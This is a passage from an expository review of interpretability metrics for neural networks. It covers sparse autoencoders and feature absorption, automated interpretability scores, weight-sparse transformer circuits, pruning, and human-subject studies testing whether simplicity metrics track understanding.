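The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty from LASSO, again a stand-in for the L0 count, but applied to the activity of units instead of weights. The columns of *D* have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every entry of *h* and double every column, which would halve the penalty without switching off any units. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the K most active units for each input.

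A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting one against the other, and call a design better if it reconstructs more accurately at the same L0. For a more practical measure of reconstruction, they put x̂ back into the language model in place of *x* and check how well the model still predicts the next word:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

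Here H is the model's prediction loss with the original activations, H* the loss with the reconstructed ones, and H₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. If these losses were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, for example, the autoencoder would recover 95%.

Karvonen and colleagues regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many units could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each possible list of activations its own unit. This autoencoder would get the best possible score on the metric, but people would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

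*Sparse Transformer* provides a less extreme example, in which the researchers knew which units an autoencoder should find. In each layer of their language model, exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at a time. They trained an autoencoder with the same number of units and the same L0 on the output of one layer. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but its units matched the real neurons poorly. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output pattern and the closest unit was 0.465, where 1 means the same direction. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both methods had the same sparsity, so the researchers could not have used L0 to decide which one to trust.

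### Feature absorption

Pressure for sparsity can also damage the meaning of units. Suppose a language model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular patterns of length 1, one for words that start with *s* and one for "short" itself. An autoencoder with a unit for each pattern activates both. Training can instead add the first pattern to the "short" unit, so that this unit reconstructs the whole representation alone and the *s* unit stays off.

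| For the word "short" | Separate units | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | "starts with *s*" and "short" | "short" |
| L0 count | 2 | 1 |
| L1 sum | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The L1 sum falls to √2 rather than 1 because the combined pattern is longer than either part, while the unit's column must have length 1. The folded version is sparser by both measures and reconstructs the input equally well. If the design fixes the number of active units instead, folding frees a place for another unit, which can reduce the error.

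The drawback is that the "starts with *s*" unit must now stay inactive on "short", although it still activates on "silver" and "seven". Researchers call this feature absorption. It can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", because the unit for the specific concept can then represent the general one too. Karvonen and colleagues describe a unit that activates on 95% of the words starting with *s* but not on an arbitrary 5%.

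The missing cases could matter to someone using the unit as a detector, even if there are few of them. If a unit for threats of violence stays inactive on one common kind of threat because that kind has its own unit, a monitor that relies on the general unit will miss every threat of that kind. Anyone who checked the label only against examples that activate the unit would still think it was right.

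Absorption is a better candidate for an example of Goodhart's law than most of the failures in simpler models, because pressure to reduce the number of active units rewards it. Karvonen and colleagues also found that autoencoders with more active units had less absorption. However, their measure of absorption is computed from the model, so the result doesn't show how much the faulty units mislead people.

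### Scores from a language model

Most researchers let a language model stand in for the human reader. The automated interpretability score is the share of *M* new texts for which the language model, going by its own description of a unit, correctly predicts whether the unit is active:

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where yₘ records whether text *m* activates the unit, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. If half the texts activate the unit, guessing scores 0.5.

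The score measures something like simulation, but for a single unit and with a language model as the participant. It is also unlikely to detect absorption. Suppose a tenth of all words start with *s*, the "starts with *s*" unit fails to activate on 5% of them, and the test uses ten words that activate the unit and ten random words that don't. Only about one in 180 of the words that don't activate the unit is an exception such as "short", which starts with *s*. A language model that follows the description "words starting with *s*" would lose about 0.003 of its score on average, even though the description is wrong about thousands of words in a large collection of text.

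Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and evaluated them in eight ways. Lower L0 often improved the automated interpretability score, but higher L0 reduced absorption and improved reconstruction. They describe the better interpretability score as a benefit for "human interpretability", although a language model assigned it. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and say no single value suits every task.

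Making the autoencoder larger also had mixed effects. With more units, the automated score generally rose, but absorption got worse in every design. It got only slightly worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific units together. That design had the best results on absorption and several other tests, but its trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was middling, so a team using that trade-off to choose a design, as is usual, would have passed it over.

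### An audit of the evaluations

Several tests are better than one only if each measures something real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which he co-authored. He could check only some of them against a known right answer. To do so, he trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could measure how closely each autoencoder's units matched those features.

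The artificial features have no connection to real text, so he could not check the automated interpretability score in this way. He could check three kinds of evaluation:

- Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept from just a few units.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the units most important for one concept and checks whether the classifiers for other concepts are unharmed.
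- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting a few units removes the confusion.

The table gives the rank correlation between each evaluation and the match to the true features. The sparse probing classifier used 1, 4 or 16 units, and the other two evaluations deleted 10, 100 or 500.

| Evaluation | Fewest units | Middle setting | Most units |
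|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed concepts | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 deletions, spurious correlation removal tends to give worse autoencoders higher scores. Even with ten deletions, its best setting, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing was much more reliable. But at its largest setting, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the easiest concepts, even though their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

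Chanin could measure only the consistency of the automated interpretability score. Repeated runs on the same autoencoder varied little, and he calculates that a single-run difference of more than 0.016 is probably real. This precision is good, but the threshold is still several times larger than the loss from absorption in the invented example. He then compared four similar variants of one design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from training noise, and the automated interpretability score was not one of them.

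A more serious doubt about the score comes from a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Chanin, in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability. If random features can score as well as learned ones, a high score is weak evidence that the units reflect how the model works, though they could still be easy to describe. A random direction might happen to respond to words about food, for example, without the model using it.

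### Does a higher score make a unit more useful?

Another way to validate the score is to see whether the units it favours are good for something. In steering, a researcher adds a unit's pattern to a language model's activations to change what the model writes:

x_steered = x + αmv

where *v* is the unit's column of *D*, *m* is a typical size for its activity, such as its maximum, and α sets the strength. Adding the pattern of a "cake" unit should make the model write about cake.

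Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, with L0 values from about 50 to 820. A language model judged the descriptions of the units. A language model also rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so fluent text that lacks the concept scores badly.

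Across all 90 autoencoders, Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the higher interpretability score is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and statistically indistinguishable from zero among the densest.

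Part of this modest correlation may come from the descriptions rather than the units, because both scores depend on a description that a language model wrote. If the description is poor, the judge will predict the unit's activity badly and look for the wrong concept in the steered text.

Wang and colleagues then developed a way to select units that strongly affect the next word. Selecting these units raised the average steering score by a factor of about two or more, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smallest of the three models. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this step (τ = −0.07, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07).

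That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The second τ is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from choosing better units, not the final steering score. An autoencoder that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but steers better before and after. The result shows that interpretability scores don't predict which autoencoders will benefit most from the selection, but they may still predict how well the chosen units steer.

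Steering a model is a different goal from understanding it. A mechanic can understand an engine part well and also know that turning it does nothing. The weak correlation is a reason not to use the interpretability score to measure usefulness, but it isn't evidence that people fail to understand the high-scoring units.

### Building sparsity into the neurons

Instead of adding an autoencoder afterwards, a designer can train a language model whose own neurons are sparsely active. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tried this in 2022 with an activation function they called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

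SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight, which is much larger for the highest values in the layer. Four neurons with values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 end up at about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. This favours a few strongly active neurons over many weakly active ones, which should make the network less likely to spread a concept thinly across a layer.

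With SoLU, a larger share of neurons seemed to respond to a single recognisable concept, and the model predicted text about as well as before. People judged the neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from, so the study is an early and fairly direct test of whether changing sparsity changes how readable neurons look to people.

But *Sparse Transformer* recounts the same researchers' warning that SoLU's lower average activity may hide neurons with several meanings rather than eliminate them. A value of 0.02 is small, but later parts of the network can still use it. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest responses would see one neat concept and miss the rest. If that happens, training has made the strong responses easier to understand by moving the other meanings into weak responses that people don't inspect.

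*Sparse Transformer* prevents this by setting all but the eight most active neurons in each layer to exactly zero. The paper's automated score of 0.866 comes from 100 neurons that GPT-4o-mini judged. A dense model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605. This comparison is more informative than the one at equal width, because a sparser model could otherwise look clearer simply by doing less. Korznikov is the first author of both this paper and the study with random features. The two results can both be right, because the score distinguishes these two models but can't show that a model uses the units that can be described.

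The researchers also personally inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. This evidence comes from human judgment, but the judges had built the model, knew which model they were looking at, and did not inspect the dense model's neurons in the same way.

Sparsity made the model somewhat worse at prediction, but adding neurons could make up for this. By the paper's formula, a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to reach the same loss. The model has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, so it's unclear whether such a small increase would be enough for a large model.

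### Circuits in networks with sparse weights

A person who understands every neuron still needs to know how the neurons work together. A circuit is a set of connected units that is enough to perform a task, and its size is another simplicity metric. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao notes that sparse weights naturally lead to sparse circuits if one treats the network's own neurons and channels as its features. When most weights are zero, each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

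In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, their algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The training also keeps about three-quarters of the activations at zero.

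The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a second algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the network frozen at its average activity. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

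Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they spent about a day on each of three circuits to see whether they could understand them. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which kind it is, and an attention head, a part of the network that copies information between positions, carries that record to the last position.

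The circuit for nested lists gave the more convincing result. The network averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close one bracket or two. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the network to close only one bracket when it needed to close two. When they tested the complete model, it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

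This is a form of counterfactual simulation, because people read a circuit and correctly predicted how the output would change with the input. It's also error detection, since they found a weakness they had not been looking for. But they chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and nobody tried the same prediction with a dense model's circuit. The experiment therefore shows that people can understand some small circuits, but it doesn't show how much the 16-fold reduction helped.

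Circuit size also doesn't measure all the work needed to understand a circuit. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The main components of the nested-list circuit have 283 such connections, and some minor components have another 1,217. Someone who started from the network, without a task to guide the search, would have to work out which connections to ignore. Gao and colleagues think this might be possible for quotation marks but would probably be difficult for nested lists.

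The networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as the units of sparse autoencoders, which suggests that special training may not always be necessary. However, equally sparse units may still differ in how easily people can interpret them.

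#### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Searching for a small circuit optimises a simplicity metric, but it can produce a circuit that doesn't reflect how the full network works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites earlier work in which similar methods found circuits that performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the search must have created the ability by choosing which parts to keep. Drori found that circuits from weight-sparse language models also look interpretable, but argues that they can misrepresent what the full model does. He advises researchers not to optimise only for small circuits and good task performance.

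When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the network depended on those parts. It might still use them differently from how the isolated circuit does. They accept that their method of freezing the other parts is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows such a mismatch in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder imitates a network using units that can each contribute to several later layers. It could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs were the same, and the shortcuts may look simpler, but a person who studied them would learn the wrong procedure.

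### Explaining weights one at a time

A circuit describes a network's behaviour on one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds across ordinary text. They used four models: the model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained with the same architecture, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

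Their method sets one weight to zero and finds the words where the network's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs to identify those words. For example, the program for one weight checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". To score a program, the researchers switch the weight back on only for the words it identifies. If this restores the network's performance, and switching the weight on only for the other words does not, the program has correctly identified when the weight matters.

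A language model writes the descriptions here, but the score comes from the network's own behaviour, which makes it harder for a merely plausible description to pass. The program must also apply to no more than half of all words, so one that applies to every word can't count as an explanation.

The best of 100 programs may have scored well by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested each winner on new text. The table gives the share of non-zero weights whose winning program passed.

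| Model | Text used to choose the program | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fall from left to right is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Nearly all of the dense models' apparent successes came from selection. The sparse models kept a substantial number of theirs under stricter testing, so their advantage grew. The comparison between Drori's two models is the best evidence in the table that sparsity is responsible for this advantage, because they share an architecture and a training text.

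Even so, most non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Drori also points out that the zeros are trivially easy to interpret. Out of 10,000 weights, a network that is 98% sparse has about 200 that aren't zero. At Drori's rates, about 19 of those would have a reliable description and 181 would not. The dense network would have about 150 weights with a reliable description and 9,850 without one. Most of the reduction in unexplained weights therefore comes from having fewer non-zero weights.

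Most of the descriptions also just check for a particular word or its neighbour, and they specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. The pass rates shifted by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, though the order of the four models stayed the same. No one tested whether the descriptions help people predict what the network does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that future networks could be trained to increase the share of interpretable weights. Their measure would then become a training target, and networks might learn weights that are easy to describe while doing the difficult computation elsewhere.

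### Pruning a finished network

Training a sparse network from the start takes a lot of compute. It takes much less to prune a finished network, which means deleting most of its weights and then training it a little more to recover its accuracy. If sparsity by itself made networks easier to understand, pruning should have the same benefit as sparse training.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on vision transformers, networks that classify images. The researchers compared pruned and dense models by their weights, single neurons, sparse autoencoder units, circuits for particular image classes, and attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter for a prediction. They regard the class circuits as the most direct test of whether decisions become simpler. In one network, DeiT-III, pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups, but it did not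 make the class circuits more modular.

Extra training after pruning also changes a network, so such comparisons need a control for it. The researchers gave the dense model extra training without pruning it, to avoid attributing effects of the training to pruning.

They also found that a common test would have given a misleadingly good result. The test deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and counts a fast drop in the network's confidence as a sign of a good map. Pruned networks scored better, but they lost confidence quickly even when pixels were deleted in random order, because pruning had made them more fragile.

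Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, they report "sweet spots", levels of pruning at which vision networks became more interpretable, generalised better and agreed more closely with human perception. Their interpretability results concern attribution methods, so they don't contradict the finding about class circuits. These methods could highlight more sensible parts of an image after pruning even if the network still combined those parts in as complicated a way as before.

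#### Training for sparsity or pruning afterwards

The disagreement with Gao and colleagues probably arises because their networks learned under the sparsity constraint. A network that has few connections throughout training has to learn a solution that works with few connections. Pruning starts with a finished dense network, which has already spread its concepts over many neurons, and removes the least necessary connections. The remaining ones may still carry out the same tangled calculation.

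This is plausible, but the two methods are less different than they sound. Gao and colleagues also start with a dense network and gradually reduce the number of non-zero weights, and pruned networks continue to learn after weights are deleted. The methods differ in how much the network learns while it has few non-zero weights. If that is what matters, longer training after pruning should slowly produce simpler circuits, which would be easy to test.

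The studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Gao and colleagues used Python code and tasks with two possible answers, while the vision study used photographs. Gao and colleagues kept as few as one weight in a thousand and also limited the activations. They counted the connections in a circuit, while the vision study tested whether circuits became more modular, and a circuit can lose connections without dividing into clearer groups.

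To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same kind of network both ways, to the same final sparsity and accuracy, and compare the circuits for the same tasks. Until then, training under the constraint is the most likely explanation for the difference, but it isn't established. Either way, the share of zero weights is a poor guide to how simple a network's decisions are, because it doesn't show how the zeros got there.

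### Where people did the judging

People contributed only a small part of this evidence, and often they were the researchers who had built the model.

| Work | Judged by people | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Neurons, without knowing the model | – |
| Karvonen and colleagues | – | Descriptions of units |
| Wang and colleagues | – | Descriptions of units and steered text |
| *Sparse Transformer* | 20 neurons, by the researchers | 100 neurons |
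| Gao and colleagues | Three circuits, by the researchers | – |

The work on individual weights is not evidence for or against the claim that sparsity tracks human understanding, because its scores come from deleting weights rather than from testing people. The sparse decision layers of Wong and colleagues remain the clearest case in which outside participants predicted a neural network's behavior better when part of it was sparser.

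Even the blinded judgements of SoLU neurons are closer to ratings of plausibility than to simulation, because they rely on people recognising a concept in a neuron's strongest examples. A person could recognise the concept and still be wrong about when the neuron is active. Colin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding task, in which people predict where a feature activates. Someone who believes that a unit means "starts with *s*" would expect it to activate on "short", and the wrong answer would reveal absorption that is not apparent from the label. A random sample of words would rarely include such a case, so a researcher testing for absorption has to include likely exceptions deliberately.

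## Testing a metric against people

Few researchers test claims about human understanding on people, and many of the tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found such tests in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI. Of the 128 papers with a test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three specialists. Many studies asked participants only for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the method was explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

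Researchers learn little about a simplicity metric by testing one finished method, even if they test it carefully. To validate the metric, they need to measure how well people do with several models that score differently on it, and each extra model makes the study more expensive.

### Choosing models by response time

One way to limit the cost is to choose carefully which models people see. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, let people's response times guide a search among accurate models. They score a model *M* by how quickly people can simulate it:

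score(M) = average over inputs *x* of max(0, T − t(x, M))

Here t(x, M) is the mean time people take to work out the model's output for input *x*, and T is a cap that excludes extreme times. For decision trees, the search works as follows:

1. Train 500 trees with randomly chosen settings, and consider only those above an accuracy threshold.
2. Show one tree to a group of people, ask them to predict its output for eight inputs, and record their times.
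3. Estimate the times for the untested trees, assuming that trees which rely on similar features take similar amounts of time.
4. Test the tree with the lowest value of μ − σ next, where μ is its estimated time and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Then update the estimates and repeat.

Subtracting the uncertainty from the estimate makes the search try trees that might be fast. It tries a tree with an estimate of 23 seconds and an uncertainty of 8 before one with an estimate of 20 and an uncertainty of 2. The accuracy threshold keeps the search from settling on a tree with a single leaf.

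Before recruiting anyone, Lage and colleagues tested their search on a problem with a known right answer, as the audit of sparse autoencoder evaluations did with artificial features. They used one of four metrics (number of nodes, number of features, average path length and average number of features per path) in place of measurements from people. The best tree by one metric could rank far down the list by another. Measuring the right metric on a few inputs could also find better trees than measuring the wrong one on many. This is a reason to prefer a small test with people over a precise count, although people's response times vary for reasons that don't affect a computed metric.

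The team then ran the search with machine-learning researchers, nine for a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms and seven for census data on incomes. Response times fell over ten rounds. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, but on one with the fewest features for the census data. A designer who used the same metric for both datasets might therefore have chosen a poor tree for one of them.

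That evidence is weak because it comes from one search per dataset and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. People also responded about as quickly with the chosen trees as with the best trees by the ordinary metrics, so using their response times did not produce a better model than a designer could have found with the right metric. However, it is hard to know in advance which metric that is.

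Each person answered 96 questions, including those on two comparison trees at the end. When the team tried crowd workers instead, the answers were too variable to be useful. Workers averaged 31.6 seconds per question on a tree with medium-length paths and 30.9 on one with long paths, and the margins of error overlapped. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

Response time can also become a flawed target because the score doesn't account for wrong answers, so a tree that people misread quickly would score well. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since accuracy stayed above 85%. Lage and colleagues note that designers could use another measure instead, such as error detection.

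### Screening with simulated users

Testing explanations on simulated users costs even less. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Nofshin, Brown and colleagues used simulated users to decide which explanations were worth testing on people. Each explanation was a list of weights, one per input feature. The team optimised some explanations for sparsity, some for robustness (staying the same for similar inputs), some for both, and some only for faithfulness to the model. They made the first three kinds as faithful as the sparsity and robustness constraints allowed.

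The simulated user was a small decision tree, at most two questions deep, trained on ten examples of a task. It received numbers rounded to one significant figure, to imitate human limits. A second version, meant to represent someone short of time, predicted the model's output by combining only the two features with the largest weights.

Across 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, different explanations came out ahead in different tasks. The team chose four combinations to test on people:

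- For checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, the faithful explanations should be best.
- For counterfactual simulation, the robust ones should be best.
- For ordinary simulation, the faithful and sparse ones should be equally good.
- For ordinary simulation under time pressure, the sparse ones should be best.

The researchers recruited 287 people online and kept the 156 who passed comprehension checks, which left about ten for each kind of explanation in each test. Participants studied ten examples about the health of imaginary aliens and then answered 30 questions.

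Of the 17 differences that the simulated users had predicted, seven held among all participants and none was reversed. The predictions failed most clearly for ordinary simulation, where only one of four differences was statistically significant. Under time pressure, none of the five predicted differences was significant. Simulation required the most mental arithmetic, and the scores suggested that some participants had worked out how to use the explanation while others were guessing. The simulated users had no equivalent of the participants who guessed.

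Thirteen of the 17 differences held among the better-performing half of each group. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that the simulation matches high-performing users, but two of their choices weaken this result. They picked the better half after seeing the scores, which left about five people per group and made each group look more uniform than it was. This makes it easier to mistake chance differences for real ones. They had also chosen many of the test questions because the simulated user got them right only with the supposedly best explanation.

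A prediction could also be correct for the wrong reason. In the counterfactual task, some people given robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the model's behaviour from the ten examples, perhaps because an explanation that never changed was easy to ignore. In the forbidden-feature task, people beat the simulated users because they treated any non-zero weight as evidence that the model used the feature, while the decision tree had learned a cutoff that was too high.

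People did significantly worse on the forbidden-feature task with sparse explanations than with faithful ones. The model often gave the forbidden feature a weight as small as 0.05, and sparse explanations tended to leave it out. An auditor given explanations optimised to use few features could therefore miss what they were looking for. But the experiment compared one level of sparsity with none, so it can't show whether a milder limit would have been harmless.

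### Rating the features

Designers can also ask people once how well they understand the inputs, then reuse the answers for many models. A loan applicant probably knows what "income" means but may not know what a lender means by "character", although each adds one to a feature count. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents questionnaires for rating features, developed with 1,440 participants. The questions cover whether people understand a feature, how it is measured, and why it might help with the prediction. The scores reflect how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

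In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to choose features for models that predict whether customers will leave a phone company and whether patients smoke. An algorithm first found the ten most informative features, and they kept the five that people rated easiest to understand. For comparison, they also trained models on the five most informative features. Difficulty in the table runs from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest).

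| Model | Accuracy, most informative five | Accuracy, understandable five | Mean difficulty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15, 1.84 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06, 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56, 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56, 2.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed. All the models use five inputs, so they have the same sparsity, and any gain in understanding comes from what the inputs mean. The ratings were rough. They came from 54 people whose opinions on each feature varied widely, and "hearing (left)" was rated the hardest feature in the medical data, probably because people didn't know its scale.

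The method can also select redundant inputs. The software split the customer's contract type into separate yes-or-no inputs, each with the same difficulty score as "contract". The selection for the decision tree included both "month-to-month" and "two year", so the five inputs covered only four original features. One resulting explanation listed the customer's contract as two-year and, separately, as not month-to-month.

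In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected new ratings and showed people explanations of random forests. Some participants rated individual explanations, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods. Others chose the more understandable explanation from a pair, and they picked the one with understandable features more often than chance. People may notice a small difference more easily when they see both versions together. Both tests measured opinion, so they do not show whether the chosen features help people predict a model's output or catch its mistakes.

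### A test for Goodhart's law

These methods help designers find good models or explanations, but none of them establishes whether a metric stops tracking understanding once it becomes a target. That requires a comparison between ordinary models and optimised ones:

1. Train many models on one dataset without any pressure on the metric, and keep those with nearly the same predictive accuracy.
2. Assign people at random to a sample of these models, measure simulation and error detection, and fit a line that relates performance to the metric.
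3. Optimise the metric at several strengths, from several random starts, while holding predictive accuracy at the same level.
4. Give the optimised models to new people, and compare their performance with the line.

Suppose people correctly simulate ordinary trees with 20 leaves 70% of the time and ordinary trees with 10 leaves 80% of the time. If a new group of people also scores 80% on optimised trees with 10 leaves, the link between leaf count and accuracy still holds for optimised trees. If they score 70%, optimisation has halved the number of leaves without making the trees easier to simulate.

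The regressional form of Goodhart's law could not alone explain such a shortfall, because the line already gives the average performance at each score, including models that score well by luck. A clear drop below the line means the optimised models differ from ordinary ones with the same score. They might have stranger conditions or fit more of the computation into each question. If the optimised trees are smaller than any ordinary tree in the sample, the comparison is less certain, because there is no data in that range to support the line.

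Using a single dataset keeps small models from looking good just because their problems are easy. Requiring equal predictive accuracy keeps the designer from simplifying a model until it no longer works. The new participants should also see some of the ordinary models that the original group saw, in case the new group is better or worse at the task.

Lage and colleagues built a suitable pool of accurate models, and Nofshin and colleagues tested optimised explanations on people. Neither team fitted the relationship between a simplicity metric and human understanding on ordinary models and then checked whether it held after optimisation.

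#### How many answers it takes

To compare two groups with true accuracies of p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 70% and 80%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

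Detecting a smaller difference takes many more answers. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090 per group. A small study that finds no significant drop after models are optimised for a metric may have missed a real one, so it is weak evidence that the metric still tracks human understanding.

Answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who understands one question will probably understand the next. If each person answers *k* questions and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the required number of answers rises by a factor of

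1 + (k − 1)ρ

If each person answers ten questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 550 answers, or 55 people rather than 29. The correlation can be much higher. It is one third if the questions are yes-or-no and half the participants answer them all correctly while the other half guess. Ten people answering 30 questions each would then provide only as much information as 28 independent answers. Groups in the aliens study were about that size, which may help explain why so few of the predicted differences were significant.

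The researchers also need several models in each group. Thousands of answers about one optimised tree would show whether that tree is confusing, but not whether optimisation tends to produce confusing trees.

### Whether the results carry over to real decisions

A study with enough answers can still have the wrong participants. Suh and colleagues found that researchers often recruited college students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Comprehension checks narrow the sample further, and in the 2019 rule-set experiments they excluded well over half of the recruits. A metric that works for people who pass these checks may not work for those who fail, who could include many of a system's users. Tasks can also be too easy. When nearly everyone answers correctly, as in the animal-classification study, a harmful change to the model may not affect participants' accuracy.

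The task itself may also be misleading. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with a real decision. Both involved photographs of food, a question about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and a pretend AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

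In the simulation task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them also saw explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
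| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Nothing in the simulation task's results suggested that people would catch more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. People trusted one type of explanation more in the simulation task and the other type more in the decision task, where the type they trusted more left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

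They suggest that mental effort explains the difference. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but when making their own decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. An interview study fits this account. Its 11 participants thought aloud while doing the decision task, which may have made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the simulation task had.

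This is good evidence that simulation results may not carry over to decisions, but it comes from one topic and two types of explanation. Neither experiment varied a simplicity metric, and trust reversed between the tasks but performance did not. A metric might predict both simulation and error detection in other settings, but researchers would have to measure both to find out.

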